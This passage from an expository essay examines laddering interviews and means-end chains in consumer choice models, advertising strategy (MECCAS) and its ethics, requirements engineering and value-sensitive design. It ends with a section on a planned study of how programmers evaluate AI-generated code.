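where $W(s)$ is the probability of belonging to group $s$, $P(i \mid s)$ is the probability that a member chooses option $i$, and $F(y \mid s)$ is the probability that a member makes link $y$. Suppose half of all buyers link thick yoghurt to feeling full and choose it 70% of the time, while the other half link it to getting fat and choose it 20% of the time. Without the ladders, a researcher can only predict 45% for everyone. With them, the prediction for each buyer becomes 70% or 20%. The model needs data from many people, for example from the association pattern technique, and Hartl presents it without data.

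The most informative test comes from transport research. *Incorporating Mental Representations in Discrete Choice Models of Travel Behaviour* (Arentze, Dellaert and Chorus, 2013) used data from 180 students at two Dutch universities. The students imagined they had moved to an unfamiliar city for an internship and had to go shopping on a working day. An interviewer used a form of laddering to find out which attributes and benefits (equivalent to consequences on a ladder) they considered. The interviewer coded each answer on the spot, using a list the students couldn't see, and checked the interpretation with them. Afterwards the students said whether they would go by car, bus or bicycle.

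| | Guessing | Model without the interview | Model with the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the 180 choices | −197.8 | −139.8 | −97.9 |
| Typical probability given to the student's actual choice | 33% | 46% | 58% |
| Adjusted fit (0 = no better than guessing) | 0 | 0.283 | 0.414 |

The percentages are geometric means, calculated from the log-likelihoods. The interview improved the fit much more than chance would explain, even allowing for the 16 extra parameters. Arentze and colleagues conclude that what people say about their considerations reveals essential information about their choices.

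This is good evidence that the interviews were related to the choices, but the model without interview data was easy to beat. Every student saw the same city, with the same distances and costs, so that model was based on little except how popular each way of travelling was. Almost any relevant fact about individual students, such as whether they like cycling, could have improved it. The study doesn't include a model based on attribute ratings, so it can't show that laddering predicts better than asking people how important parking or cost is to them.

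The order of the tasks matters too, because a student who has just told an interviewer that cycling is healthy may choose the bicycle to be consistent. The researchers also measured the model's fit on the same choices they used to estimate it, and a model with more parameters often does less well on new choices. The interviews ended at benefits such as health and saving effort or money, so they provide no evidence about the terminal values that marketers put at the top of their maps.

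### How good are attribute ratings?

Ratings would be less useful if people didn't know which features mattered to them. Bilovich (2018), in *Beyond Introspection*, tested this with groceries such as milk and eggs. Shoppers stated how important each attribute was, using several kinds of scale, and also chose between hypothetical products. Their choices corresponded closely to sales data from a large British supermarket chain. But the scales put the attributes in conflicting orders and couldn't consistently identify even the most important one.

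Bilovich found that even ethical consumers, who think harder about their shopping, failed to report correctly what drove their decisions. But when he studied the attitudes of urban Pakistanis towards the United States, direct questions and indirect measures agreed. The people choosing homes in the studies by Morris and colleagues were often accurate too. People may know more about opinions they have had to defend, or decisions they have just made with care, than about why they pick up a particular carton of milk.

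Bilovich's result affects how a laddering interview should begin, though he didn't test ladders. If a respondent can't identify the attribute that matters most in her choices, an interviewer who uses the respondent's importance ratings to choose distinctions may spend the hour asking why the wrong ones matter to her.

### Which level of the ladder drives the preference

Reynolds and Gutman themselves cite a finding from cognitive differentiation analysis that casts doubt on self-report. Reynolds and Sutrick developed this statistical technique in the 1980s to find out whether someone's preferences follow the attributes, the consequences or the values on her ladder.

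The respondent sorts or rates pairs of brands by how much she prefers one brand to the other. She then says how much each brand has or satisfies each entry on her ladder. The researcher calculates how well the differences between brands on each entry match the differences in preference. The technique requires only the order of the differences, not their exact size.

Anna's yoghurts can illustrate a simplified version of the index. Suppose she strongly prefers brand A to C, moderately prefers A to B, and slightly prefers B to C. The other rows show how far apart she rates each pair on three entries from her ladder.

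| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in preference | Medium | Large | Small |
| Gap in "thick texture" | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Gap in "keeps me full" | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gap in "accomplishment" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the pairs by "keeps me full" gives the same order as Anna's preferences. Ranking them by thickness doesn't, because she finds A and B equally thick but still prefers A. If she says that thickness decides, she has picked the wrong level. But with only three brands, an entry unrelated to her preferences would match their order by chance about one time in six, so a real analysis needs more brands.

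Reynolds and Gutman say people are not particularly good at recognising which way of evaluating brands best separates the ones they like from the ones they don't, or at which level they are judging. They give no figures, but refer to Reynolds (1985), *Implications for value research*, for the method and results. That article covers two tasks, judging how different products are and judging which is better. Borgardt's review summarises such work as showing that preferences draw on the more abstract parts of a chain, while judgements of difference draw on the more concrete ones.

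Reynolds and Gutman conclude that researchers should be suspicious of surveys in which people rate their own reasons. The same suspicion applies to laddering, since a respondent who doesn't know at which level she decides can't reveal it by answering why-questions. It also applies to the analysis, which relies on her ratings of the brands. Someone who likes a yoghurt may rate it higher on everything, much as Nisbett and Wilson's students did with the likeable teacher. This effect should be strongest for vague entries. It is fairly easy to tell whether a yoghurt is thick but hard to judge how much it contributes to accomplishment, so liking the yoghurt can easily determine the second rating. That alone could make preferences seem to depend on the abstract end of the ladder. To check, the researcher could have other people rate the brands, or measure the thickness in a laboratory.

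Another difficulty is that a respondent who believes thick yoghurt keeps her full will tend to rate the same brands highly for both thickness and fillingness. The analysis can separate the two levels only if some brands have one quality without the other.

### Being mentioned and being important

Kilwinger and van Dam distinguish three meanings of "important". An attribute is salient if it comes to mind easily, relevant if the person links it to her values, and determinant if it affects her judgement and choice. Free elicitation at the start of an interview mostly finds salient attributes, and the why-questions explore their relevance, but neither measures whether they are determinant. For example, almost every airline passenger might mention safety and link it to family, but someone who thinks all the airlines on a route are equally safe will choose by price or departure time.

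Dellaert, Arentze and colleagues (2014), in *Decomposing the Utility of Complex Alternatives from Mental Representation of Decisions*, have a model of why some reasons come to mind and others don't. Thinking about a reason takes effort, so a person considers it only if it helps enough to tell the options apart. In the model, the gain from considering a reason is

$$Z = \alpha \cdot s_{AB} \cdot s_{DA}$$

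where $\alpha$ is the strength of the need at that moment, $s_{AB}$ is how strongly the attribute affects the benefit, and $s_{DA}$ is how much the decision affects the attribute. The person considers the reason only if $Z$ is larger than the mental cost $C$.

Suppose Anna's need for good health has a strength of 9 and her wish to avoid snacks has a strength of 4. She thinks thickness has a small effect on health (0.2) and a large one on snacking (0.8). Her choice of yoghurt completely determines the thickness, so $s_{DA}$ is 1. The gain is 1.8 for health and 3.2 for avoiding snacks. If the cost is 2.5, she will think only of avoiding snacks, although health matters more than twice as much to her. An analyst who took the missing link to mean that she doesn't care about health would be wrong.

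The opposite mistake is also possible. In the model, the overall effect of attribute $j$ is a sum over all the benefits $i$ it affects:

$$\beta_j = \sum_i \alpha_i\, s_{ij}\, \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is +1 if the attribute helps with the benefit and −1 if it hurts. For someone deciding whether to cycle, physical exercise might count +3 for health and −3 for saving effort. These would cancel out, so exercise would come up twice in the interview but make no difference to the decision. Because the sign can't be determined from mentions alone, Dellaert and colleagues fill it in from general knowledge, or suggest asking the respondent.

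They applied the model to 594 people planning an imaginary shopping trip, and used the reasons these people considered to estimate how much each attribute and benefit was worth to them. They recommend the model where real choices vary too little to analyse, as with health care facilities. But the method uses no data on choices, so it assumes that what people mention is connected to what they prefer, which a sceptic would want to test. The model also assumes that reasons people don't consider have no effect. The word pairs in Nisbett and Wilson's detergent study show that this isn't always true.

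### Checking a ladder against a forced choice

A researcher can test a ladder with a few extra questions, as long as the options separate things that normally go together. For Anna, this would work as follows.

1. **Write down the predictions first.** If she wants thickness only because it keeps her full, she should prefer a thin yoghurt that keeps her full to a thick one that doesn't. Somebody other than the interviewer should make the predictions, using only the written ladder.

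2. **Separate each pair of neighbouring entries.** Offer her those two yoghurts at the same price. If she takes the thick one, she wants thickness for some other reason, perhaps because she likes how it feels. Then move up a step, with one yoghurt that keeps her full but leaves her craving snacks, and another that does the reverse.

3. **Add a price.** Raise the price of the option she prefers until she switches. The amount shows how much the feature is worth to her.

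4. **Include reasons she didn't give.** Offer her a returnable jar, because she rated the environment highly in the survey, and a feature that other respondents often mentioned. If she will pay more for the jar than for thickness, the interview missed something that matters to her.

5. **Make at least one choice real.** Tell her beforehand that she will receive one of the yoghurts she chooses, picked at random, and will pay its price out of a small sum provided for the purpose. This works only for products that exist, so some of the artificial pairs have to remain hypothetical.

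6. **Change the order for half of the respondents.** Have them choose first and do the interview a week later. If ladders match choices well only when the interview comes first, people are probably choosing to be consistent with what they said.

7. **Compare the predictions with simpler ones.** With eight choices between two options, a coin would get seven or more right about 3.5% of the time. But most people may prefer the same options, so a better comparison is with predictions from another respondent's ladder and from Anna's own attribute ratings. If the ratings predict her choices just as well, the researcher could have replaced the hour of why-questions with a short form, at least for the purpose of prediction.

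## Using ladders to design advertising

Reynolds and Gutman list several uses for a finished map, such as assessing brands and grouping customers by what they value. They suggest that it mainly benefits the people who plan advertising.

Planning a campaign starts with choosing a path from an attribute to a value. The wine-cooler map has 23 such paths, and each is a possible campaign. To narrow them down, Reynolds and Gutman count how often each attribute leads to each value. Of the 58 ladders that reached a value, half ended at accomplishment or self-esteem, which they call achievement values, and half at the social values of belonging and family life. A high price led to achievement values in 12 of 17 cases, while "less alcohol" and "filling" led to social values in all ten. A company selling a low-alcohol cooler would therefore probably choose a social theme, and one selling an expensive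 cooler an achievement theme.

The best path may differ between audiences. *An Application of Means-End Analysis in a Cross-Cultural Context* compares the chains that Anglo and Hispanic respondents gave for cars, and the two most prominent chains weren't the same in both groups.

### From a chain to an advertisement

In 1983, Jerry Olson and Thomas Reynolds proposed the Means–Ends Conceptualization of Components of Advertising Strategy (MECCAS), a five-part framework for turning a chain into an advertising plan. Reynolds and Gutman define the parts but don't work through an example, so the right-hand column below illustrates them with the wine-cooler chain, which leads from less alcohol to avoiding alcohol's bad effects, then to socialising, and finally to belonging.

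| Part | What it specifies | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Driving force | The value that the campaign aims at | Belonging: being one of the group |
| Leverage point | How the advertisement connects that value to the product's features | A guest who stays sober is good company, so his friends invite him again |
| Consumer benefit | The main good consequence, stated or shown | He doesn't get drunk |
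| Message elements | The facts about the product, stated or shown | A cooler has less alcohol than a mixed drink |
| Executional framework | The plot, details and tone | Late at a party, one guest is telling a story while another sleeps on the sofa |

Textbook slides from Pearson Education (2014) add the tagline as a sixth part.

Three of the parts correspond to levels of the ladder. The driving force is a value, the consumer benefit is a consequence, and the message elements are mostly attributes. The leverage point and the execution don't correspond to any level, so the advertiser has to supply them. For example, respondents may have said that they want to belong and that coolers are weak, but somebody at the agency has to think of the guest asleep on the sofa. Reynolds and Gutman see this as an advantage because the plan guides the creative staff without dictating the advertisement, but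 it also means that a good map can still lead to a bad advertisement.

### When the link is weak

Reynolds and Gutman suggest that a campaign could strengthen a weak connection instead of relying on an established one. In their example, respondents only weakly associate less alcohol with socialising or belonging. They say that the beer brand L.A. strengthened this association in the low-alcohol part of the beer market, but give no figures on how well it worked.

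The raw ladders show only a weak tie between less alcohol and belonging. Eight of the 67 start from less alcohol, and five of those reach a value, four ending at family life and one at belonging. An advertiser who followed the respondents would therefore show a man who is still awake when his wife is free to talk, rather than the party that the suggestion about L.A. would lead to.

A missing link is only sometimes an opportunity for an advertiser. Drinkers may never have connected drinking less with fitting in, in which case an advertisement could be the first to suggest it. But they may also have thought of the connection and disagree with it, because at their parties the guest who drinks least doesn't fit in. Or the link may look weak only because so few ladders start from less alcohol. Before paying for a campaign, the advertiser could ask a larger group whether drinking less helps them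 fit in, for instance with a table like those used in the association pattern technique.

### Do these advertisements persuade better?

The standard case study is by Reynolds and Craddock, who applied the framework to the courier company Federal Express in 1988. A 2001 collection on means–end research reprints it among the chapters on developing and assessing advertising strategy. A single company's campaign can illustrate how to use the framework, but it is weak evidence that the framework improves advertising. *Case Studies in Advertising* gives one reason: a firm may advertise because it already expects sales to rise. A courier that runs new advertisements may also change its prices or service in the same year. To isolate the campaign's effect, the company would have to withhold it from some randomly chosen cities.

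Much of the practical advice has a similar basis. In *Applying Laddering Data to Communications Strategy and Advertising Practice*, Reynolds and Whitlark (1995) draw on their own experience and on discussions with advertising professionals.

Reynolds and Gutman define an effective advertisement as one that communicates at every level and links attributes to benefits and values. To measure this, they ladder the respondents, show them advertisements and collect their comments. They turn the comments into 50 or 60 statements, and respondents then say which statements fit which advertisement. This measures what viewers see in an advertisement, not whether they buy anything. Because these viewers have just spent an interview connecting the product with their values, they may also notice links that somebody watching television at home would miss.

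Fukada and Ohtsubo (1990), in *An analysis of advertising effect based on the means-end chain theory*, checked whether advertisements that do well by this definition also leave a good impression of the product. They held laddering interviews about three shampoos with 33 women at a Japanese university, and two weeks later had them match 54 statements to the shampoos' three television commercials. Another 45 women watched the same commercials and rated the shampoos on a scale from 1 to 6. The results are below.

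| Commercial | What the first group saw in it | Objective evaluation | Personal liking | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free & Free | A nearly complete chain, from ingredients to femininity and fulfilment | 3.76 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Super Mild | Little about the shampoo, but a strong image of being liked | 3.95 | 4.15 | 3.21 |
| Rejoy | Quick and easy washing, with hardly any link to values | 3.15 | 3.50 | 4.71 |

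The shampoo whose commercial had the most complete chain came last for liking and usefulness, although the framework implied that this commercial should have done best. The best-liked shampoo was Super Mild, even though 26 of the 33 women in the first group agreed that the celebrity in its commercial overshadowed the product. Only the ratings of Rejoy, which the second group found useful but not especially attractive, matched what the researchers had expected from the framework.

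Fukada and Ohtsubo think that the execution made the difference, and that means–end theory pays too little attention to it. They also suggest that Free & Free's chain was less complete than it looked, because the students thought the shampoo was for older women. This may be right, but almost any theory can be defended with an explanation added after the result. Showing the commercial to older women would have tested it. The study is also a weak test because it has only three commercials, none of them known to have been planned with MECCAS, and the ratings may reflect the shampoos as much as the advertising. Rejoy combined shampoo and conditioner in one bottle, so it would probably have seemed useful in any commercial.

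A Danish study, Bech-Larsen's *Model-based development and testing of advertising messages* (2000), comes closer to a controlled test. It compared two proposals for a campaign to get people aged 18 to 35 to eat more apples, one based on laddering interviews and MECCAS and the other on a conventional creative process. In a pretest with 500 people, the MECCAS message seemed more focused, made people think more about its content, and did better on their stated intention to buy. Bech-Larsen's summary doesn't give the size of these differences, and people don't always buy what they say they intend to.

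The bigger problem is that the study tested only one message of each kind. Five hundred viewers can show that one message beat the other, but that doesn't show that its method was better. Even if the two methods were equally good, one message would probably be better than the other, and half the time it would be the one based on MECCAS. Adding viewers wouldn't solve this, so the study would need more messages. If five pairs of teams each produced two messages, one by each method, and the MECCAS message won all five comparisons, equally good methods would produce that result only about 3% of the time.

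Such a study should also give some teams an equally detailed brief that isn't based on ladders. Bech-Larsen found that the guidelines improved communication between the agency and its client and helped them agree on what the campaign was for. If that is why the apple message did better, any clear brief might have worked as well, without the laddering interviews. Agencies might welcome that result, since Bech-Larsen reports that many practitioners regard creativity as something magical that theory shouldn't interfere with.

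Other studies test some of the framework's assumptions but not the framework itself. In a study by Appleton, people chose and ate more fruit and vegetables after a message about body weight than after one about health, and the effect was stronger in young women. The food was the same, so the benefit an advertiser chooses can matter. In *What to Say When*, Chandy, Tellis and colleagues analysed responses to advertisements for a telephone referral service. They found that arguments worked particularly well in new markets, while emotional appeals worked better in older ones. People in older markets may already know the facts, in which case an advertisement that covers every level of the chain may waste time on the lower levels.

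Recent work again suggests that an advertisement's execution deserves more attention. *Effects of image form and model body shape in healthy eating advertisements* (2026) reports that the models' body shape was the main influence on viewers' emotional responses, and that thin and obese models were more likely to cause negative emotions. An agency would not learn this from laddering interviews about vegetables.

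The *Mycoflavour consumer study*, an experiment registered to run from October 2025 to February 2026, compares health and climate messages about plant-based food and examines whether their effect on what people will pay depends on those people's values. MECCAS is based on the assumption that it does. If a climate message works equally well on people who care little about the climate, there is less reason to find out what people value before writing the advertisement.

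### Links that an advertiser put there

Marketers use the map first to describe what people value, and then to plan how to attach a product to those values. These uses conflict once the plan works, because the advertising changes the associations that the map describes.

Suppose a campaign persuades drinkers that weak coolers help them fit in. A year later, an interviewer asks a man why he likes less alcohol, and he says it keeps him on good terms with his friends. He may have learned this at parties, he may believe it because of the campaign, or he may just be repeating the most familiar reason he has heard. The ladder is the same in each case. If enough people give it, the new map will have a strong line from less alcohol to belonging, and a company that didn't know about the campaign would take the line for a fact about drinkers.

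If the man now drinks coolers to fit in, his ladder describes him correctly, wherever he got the idea. But it would be a mistake to treat the second map as evidence that the campaign appealed to a wish people already had, or to expect the link to last after the advertising stops.

Laddering separate samples before and after the campaign, both in places where it ran and in places where it didn't, would measure its effect better than asking people where they got a reason, because people are often wrong about what influenced them. If the share of respondents who mention the link rises from 5% to 20% where people saw the advertisements, and from 5% to 8% elsewhere, the campaign probably accounts for about 12 points of the 15-point rise. The coders shouldn't know where each ladder came from.

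Advertisers can also change how much people want something. Fukada and Ohtsubo count an advertisement as successful if it meets a need consumers already have or arouses one that suits the product's image. In the expectancy-value formula, convincing people that weak drinks help them fit in raises $p$, the strength of a belief. Showing a man nobody invites anymore may raise $v$, the value viewers place on fitting in, by making them worry about being left out.

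### Whether this is a fair use of people's values

Defenders of this kind of advertising usually say that it tells people how to get what they already want, and this is a good defence of some advertisements. For example, a man who wants to stay awake for his wife is better off knowing which drinks contain less alcohol, and a company that has listened to him is more likely to tell him than one that only praises its label.

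The defence depends on the link being true, which is easier to check near the bottom of the chain. Anyone can compare the alcohol in two drinks, but whether the weaker one leads to belonging depends on the drinker's friends, and a buyer who still feels left out is unlikely to blame the drink. Advertisers also leave out other means to the same end, so an advertisement for wine coolers won't mention that fruit juice has no alcohol. Nor does the defence cover an advertisement that makes people more anxious to belong, because they didn't want to belong as much before they saw it.

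One way to apply the defence is to put the advertisement's chain into plain words, such as "if you drink these, your friends will keep inviting you", and ask viewers whether they believe it. If they don't, but the advertisement still makes them buy, the advertisement isn't working by informing them.

Using ladders to design advertising also raises a problem of consent. Reynolds and Gutman recommend telling respondents that the "entire purpose" of the interview is to understand how they see the products. This isn't true if the study was commissioned to plan a campaign. A woman who explains that she wants to be just like her co-workers may not expect an agency to use that wish to sell drinks to other women in new jobs, and she might have said less if she had known. Reynolds and Gutman also allow interviewers to confide made-up personal stories, which makes the problem worse, and they don't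 suggest telling respondents afterwards that the stories were invented. Hall and colleagues did tell their shoppers afterwards about the deception with the double-ended jam jars.

Both faults are easy to correct. The interviewer can say at the start that a company will use the answers to plan its advertising, and can leave out the invented story. Some respondents will be more guarded, but the advertiser has no right to answers that people would withhold if they knew the purpose of the interview.

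Even if the respondents fully consent, the far larger number of people who see the campaign have not. For them, the important questions are what is being sold and whether the claims about it are true. *Translating means-end research into advertising strategy using the meccas model* describes how researchers turned male German recreational athletes' motives for buying anabolic supplements into six strategies for print advertisements. A health agency could use the same motives to discourage the athletes from buying the supplements. The map of motives would be equally accurate for both campaigns, so its accuracy can't justify either.

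The problem remains even when the cause is good. Appleton's message about body weight got people to eat more fruit and vegetables, and few reported adverse effects. But it appealed to a concern about weight, and it worked best on young women. A health campaign that relies on this concern should also check whether it makes people think worse of their bodies, because measuring how much fruit and vegetables they eat won't show that.

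## Using ladders to set requirements for technology

Advertisers usually have to sell a product as it is, but engineers can still change it, so they have their own reason to ask why a customer wants a feature. A requested feature is a means to an end, and often just the first means the customer thought of. An engineer who knows the end can look for a cheaper or safer way to achieve it, or may find that the requested feature alone won't achieve it.

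### Up to a goal and down to the alternatives

Requirements engineers work out what a system has to do before anybody builds it. Those who use goal-oriented methods ask "why" to find the goal behind a requirement, and "how" to find ways of achieving that goal. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde (2001) demonstrates this on a planning document for automatic train control on BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit system.

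One aim in the case is to run trains closer together. An engineer who asks why learns that BART wants to serve more passengers. Asking how else BART could do that gives two more options, laying new tracks and running trains faster. Each of the three options conflicts with something else BART wants. New tracks are expensive, and the maximum speed on each stretch of track limits faster trains. Trains that run closer together must still have room to stop if the one in front derails, and asking why they need that room leads to another goal, avoiding collisions. The original request therefore serves one goal but could endanger another. A passenger who likes frequent trains would probably have told a marketing interviewer about the benefit but not the collision risk.

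Asking why can also uncover a missing requirement. The document requires that no train enter a closed gate, so that no train passes over a switch set in the wrong position. But stopping at closed gates prevents this only if the gate is closed whenever the switch is wrong, which is a separate requirement. Van Lamsweerde found it by asking why the first requirement was needed and then checking what else the goal depended on.

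For precise goals, this check can be a logical proof:

$$R,\ A,\ D \models g$$

Here $R$ is the set of requirements on the software, $A$ the assumptions about people and devices outside it, $D$ the known facts about the domain, and $g$ a goal. The goal must follow from $R$, $A$ and $D$ together. These three must not contradict one another, since anything follows from a contradiction. If $g$ doesn't follow, something is missing from $R$, $A$ or $D$. If no proof of any goal uses a requirement, that requirement is irrelevant and the engineer can drop it.

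Marketing ladders don't have to pass any such test. The woman in the snack study only has to believe that a strong taste makes her eat less, whereas the links in a ladder for a train control system have to be true. But many goals, such as "serve more passengers", are too vague for engineers to prove that a design meets them. Engineers call these soft goals and mark whether each option helps or hurts them, weakly or strongly. Van Lamsweerde called choosing between the options "by and large an open problem".

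### Laddering experts and organisations

Developers also use laddering to find out what experts know, for instance when building a program meant to reproduce a specialist's judgement. Rugg and McGeorge (1995), in *Laddering*, describe how to use, analyse and automate the technique for this purpose. They found that few people had tried to describe it, although it had long been used in many disciplines.

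In this field, laddering is sometimes used to build a hierarchy of concepts rather than to ask about ends. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues use it this way in *Laddering: Technique and Tool Use in Knowledge Acquisition*, where one of the three experiments concerned the corrosion of metals. A hierarchy of kinds of corrosion places specific types under general ones, as dachshunds are placed under dogs. It helps a program identify the damage, but the developer can't learn from it whether the plant's owner cares more about safety or the repair bill. The help page *Advanced* separates the two uses by direction, with upward questions for goals and downward ones for explanations.

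Gordon Rugg and his co-authors later used laddering to study the people around a system as well as its subject matter. *Eliciting information about organizational culture via laddering* (Rugg, Eva and colleagues, 2002) recommends the method for learning about an organisation's culture before designing a system for it. *Using laddering and on-line self-report to elicit design rationale for software* (Sherlock and Rugg, 2003) combined laddering with self-reports that people gave while they worked, to find out the reasons behind the design of web pages. Design students and professional designers knew more than members of the public and had more richly structured knowledge, but they made little explicit reference to the guidelines in the academic literature.

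The critical success chains method extends laddering to the planning of a firm's information systems. Planners had long asked managers for critical success factors, the few objectives on which an organisation's success depends. According to a grant abstract on Grantome, they had asked informally, and the factors may have been biased or incomplete as a result. In *Extending Critical Success Factors Methodology to Facilitate Broadly Participative Information Systems Planning*, Peffers, Gengler and Tuunanen (2003) link each factor down to an attribute of a possible system and up to a goal of the organisation. They also want many people in and around the organisation to take part. They expect managers who use the method to consider a wider range of ideas and more ways of achieving each objective, balance strategic and routine systems better, and allocate resources better to maintenance and small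 systems.

The Wise Marketer's *New research method helps predict customers' wants* describes how Ken Peffers and Tuure Tuunanen used the method to help the Finnish firm Digia develop software for wireless devices. The aim was to avoid products that work well but nobody wants. Showing that the method achieves this would require comparing products planned with the chains to products planned without them.

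Laddering cannot produce the "complete and unbiased" set of factors promised in the grant abstract, because the interviewer still chooses which answers to follow up. Critical success chains have another bias. They end at the organisation's goals, so a manager who wants a new system because it would enlarge her department has a strong incentive to say that it would improve customer service.

### Laddering the experience of using something

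Designers of software, games and devices use laddering to find out why people prefer one version to another. Kilwinger and van Dam report that user-experience studies typically produce less elaborate ladders than marketing studies, with comparatively more attributes and fewer values. Vero Vanden Abeele and colleagues developed the LadderUX software to analyse such data.

One plausible explanation is that these respondents have just been handling the product. Someone who has spent ten minutes with a prototype can say plenty about its buttons and sounds, but may not see what they have to do with her life. If so, an interviewer who insists on hearing a value will get many stock values.

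The middle of a ladder is often the most useful part for designers. In an example from the design magazine UXmatters, a customer chose wedding invitations on heavy card because the card makes the event seem "more formal and substantial". This matters to her because her friends had fabulous weddings and she wants hers to be on a par with them. The "more formal" answer suggests other things a designer could try, such as a different typeface or a lined envelope. Her wish to match her friends' weddings is less useful because it would fit almost any improvement, although UXmatters treats it as the deepest insight.

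Laddering also needs respondents who can explain themselves. Vanden Abeele and colleagues asked preschoolers to compare three cuddly toys that controlled a computer game. The method could show which features of the toys led to which benefits, but only children aged five and over managed the full interview. Researchers have to learn a three-year-old's preferences in another way, such as by watching which toy she picks up again.

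### Starting from values instead

Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others pioneered in the 1990s, works in the opposite direction from laddering. Designers start by asking which values a technology will affect, and for whom. They combine conceptual work on those values, empirical studies of the people concerned, and technical work on how the design helps or harms the values. *About VSD*, the movement's own introduction, distinguishes between the designers' values, the stakeholders' values, and the values that the technology explicitly supports. It also distinguishes direct stakeholders, who use the product, from indirect ones, who are affected without using it.

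The textbook chapter *Designing for Values* describes a technique called a value hierarchy, which is almost a ladder upside down. Designers start from abstract values and work down to concrete requirements. The chapter counts anyone affected by a technology as a stakeholder.

Laddering starts from features that people notice, so it can miss the ones they don't know about. *Elicitation of situated values* (Pommeranz, Detweiler and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that looks for diseased cells in medical images. No such program is right every time, so the designer has to set a threshold, where missing fewer diseased cells means raising more false alarms. The threshold can affect a patient's life, but few patients would mention it in an interview, because few know it exists. A designer who starts from patients' welfare is more likely to ask who should set the threshold.

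But designers who start from values can overlook things too. Pommeranz and colleagues describe a system one of them was developing to detect when nursing home residents had fallen and couldn't get up. The designers had identified privacy as an important value, so carers and relatives would see a virtual model of the room instead of camera pictures. But the designers had not considered the moral burden on people who could now check on a resident at any hour. They also had to allow for residents who would gladly give up some privacy to be safer.

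Interviews with relatives might have revealed the burden. Suppose a daughter likes being able to see her mother's room because it reassures her. An interviewer who asked why not, as well as why, might learn that she would feel guilty whenever she didn't look. The designers could then consider an alarm that sounds only after a fall, so nobody has to watch.

This suggests using laddering inside value-sensitive design, and Pommeranz and colleagues partly do this. They list laddering among the techniques for eliciting values, though they note that many system designers have no training in these techniques. One of their examples is a person who wants permission to work at home. She likes the flexibility of choosing where to work because governing herself is important to her. The researchers connect this to autonomy, though she never uses the word. The ladder thus shows a designer what autonomy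 means to this person at work, which a list of values would not.

They also compared several social science methods in an exploratory study and concluded that people need to think about their values in real situations. They propose a mobile app for recording such moments and a website where designers and stakeholders discuss them afterwards. The recorded moments would give an interviewer better starting points than a general question about privacy, because the same resident may want privacy while dressing and company after a fall.

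The goal-oriented methods need a similar supplement. Pommeranz and colleagues object that KAOS, the method van Lamsweerde uses for BART, doesn't record who holds each goal or who suffers if the system fails to achieve it. They also argue that a value is a judgement that something is good, and that this judgement is lost when engineers record the value as just another goal. For example, violating people's privacy may be wrong, not just disappointing like missing a target for passenger numbers.

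### Laddering people who check AI-generated code

Programmers increasingly have to judge AI-written code, and careful checking can use up the time the AI saved. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (Määttä, Arif and colleagues, 2026) describes how five researchers in Finland and Canada will ask programmers about this design problem. It is a registered report, which means that the researchers publish their plan before carrying out the main study. They have completed a preliminary survey, but the report contains no interview results.

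The survey collected 163 responses from software professionals in Finland between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these respondents, 66 agreed to further contact, and 44 remained after the researchers excluded academics and those who rarely or never use AI-generated code at work. The researchers plan to hold 20 to 50 interviews, some with laddering and some more open, until new interviews stop adding to the theory.

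A laddering interview will last about 40 minutes. It begins with scenarios that range from simple code generation to AI systems acting more autonomously. The programmer ranks them by relevance, relates the top one to experiences at work, and says what she would evaluate and how. Her answers take the place of attributes, and the interviewer then asks why each matters. At the end she ranks the finished chains and can correct them. The researchers illustrate the procedure with a programmer who avoids using AI to review AI-generated code:

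no AI review → stay aware of what the code does → professional integrity

Määttä and colleagues hope that such chains will help predict how programmers' habits change as the tools improve. The middle of the chain matters most for these predictions. If a programmer reviews code herself because AI reviewers miss errors, she may stop when they improve. But if she does it to understand her own program, a better AI reviewer won't help, though a tool that explains the code might.

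The prediction will be only as accurate as the accounts people give in interviews. The report notes that developers tend to avoid the effort of understanding code when their priority is to finish a task. A programmer may sincerely explain why careful review matters and still approve most changes after a glance. Asking about real cases should help, and comparing the interviews with records of what people reviewed would help more.

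The two researchers who will collect and analyse the data also acknowledge that they are cautious about generative AI. One is suspicious of all claims about it, and the other wouldn't rely on it for a whole project. They plan to review each other's transcripts and codes, but because both are sceptical, they may both accept too readily that a ladder ends in integrity. It would help if someone enthusiastic about these tools coded some of the same interviews.

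The researchers may also change the scenarios between interviews, because they care more about developing the theory than about comparing chains. This is reasonable for exploration, but it would make a map with counts misleading, since the first ten programmers may not have had the chance to mention a reason that the last ten gave.

### What to look for in a finished study

A reviewer of this kind of study should first ask who is missing from the interviews. Product teams tend to interview users because they are easy to find. In the nursing home, that could mean interviewing the relatives and carers who look at the screen but not the residents whose rooms it shows. The Finnish study's initial pool leaves out programmers who avoid AI-generated code, some of whom may avoid it because they find it hard to check. The researchers are free to recruit beyond this pool, and including these programmers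 would be a good reason to do so.

The next thing to examine is whether the values could decide anything. In *LadderBot*, a paper on a chatbot that conducts laddering interviews about software, Rietz gives this chain as an example:

default values → no need to fill in data repeatedly → happiness

Knowing that users value happiness doesn't help a designer choose between default entries in a form and a button that imports the data from another account. "No need to fill in data repeatedly", which is lower on the ladder, at least rules out a form that starts empty every time. A reviewer can test each value by checking which of two rival designs it supports. If it supports both, the requirement should come from further down the ladder.

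*Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (Torres, Riba and Freeman, 2015) would have trouble passing this test. It draws 84 ladders from ten interviews to examine why companies adopt tools for analysing data. The six values it found include "serving the society", "being a leader" and "passion, quality and excellence", all of which the makers of any two competing tools could claim.

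Torres and colleagues interviewed consultants, academics and businessmen and combined their answers in one map, which can hide conflicts between the groups. A consultant who advises companies on analysis may value a tool for different reasons than the manager who has to pay for it, but the combined map can't show who gave which reason.

Pooling could do more damage with the nursing-home system. Suppose twenty relatives say being able to see the room gives them peace of mind, and three residents say not being seen gives them dignity. With a cutoff of four respondents, the residents' link won't appear on the map. If the coder merges "being seen" and "not being seen" into "monitoring", and the researcher lowers the cutoff to three, the map will show monitoring leading to both peace of mind and dignity. A designer could easily take this as a reason to monitor everybody.

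Separate maps for relatives and residents would prevent this mistake, and designers could then record the conflict in a goal model. Van Lamsweerde describes goals that are compatible until a particular condition arises, and recommends that engineers look for that condition before they build the system. Here the condition might be a fall at night. Until then, the system can leave the resident unobserved and still keep her safe, but once she is on the floor, somebody has to see her or come in. The designers can ask her in advance which she would prefer.

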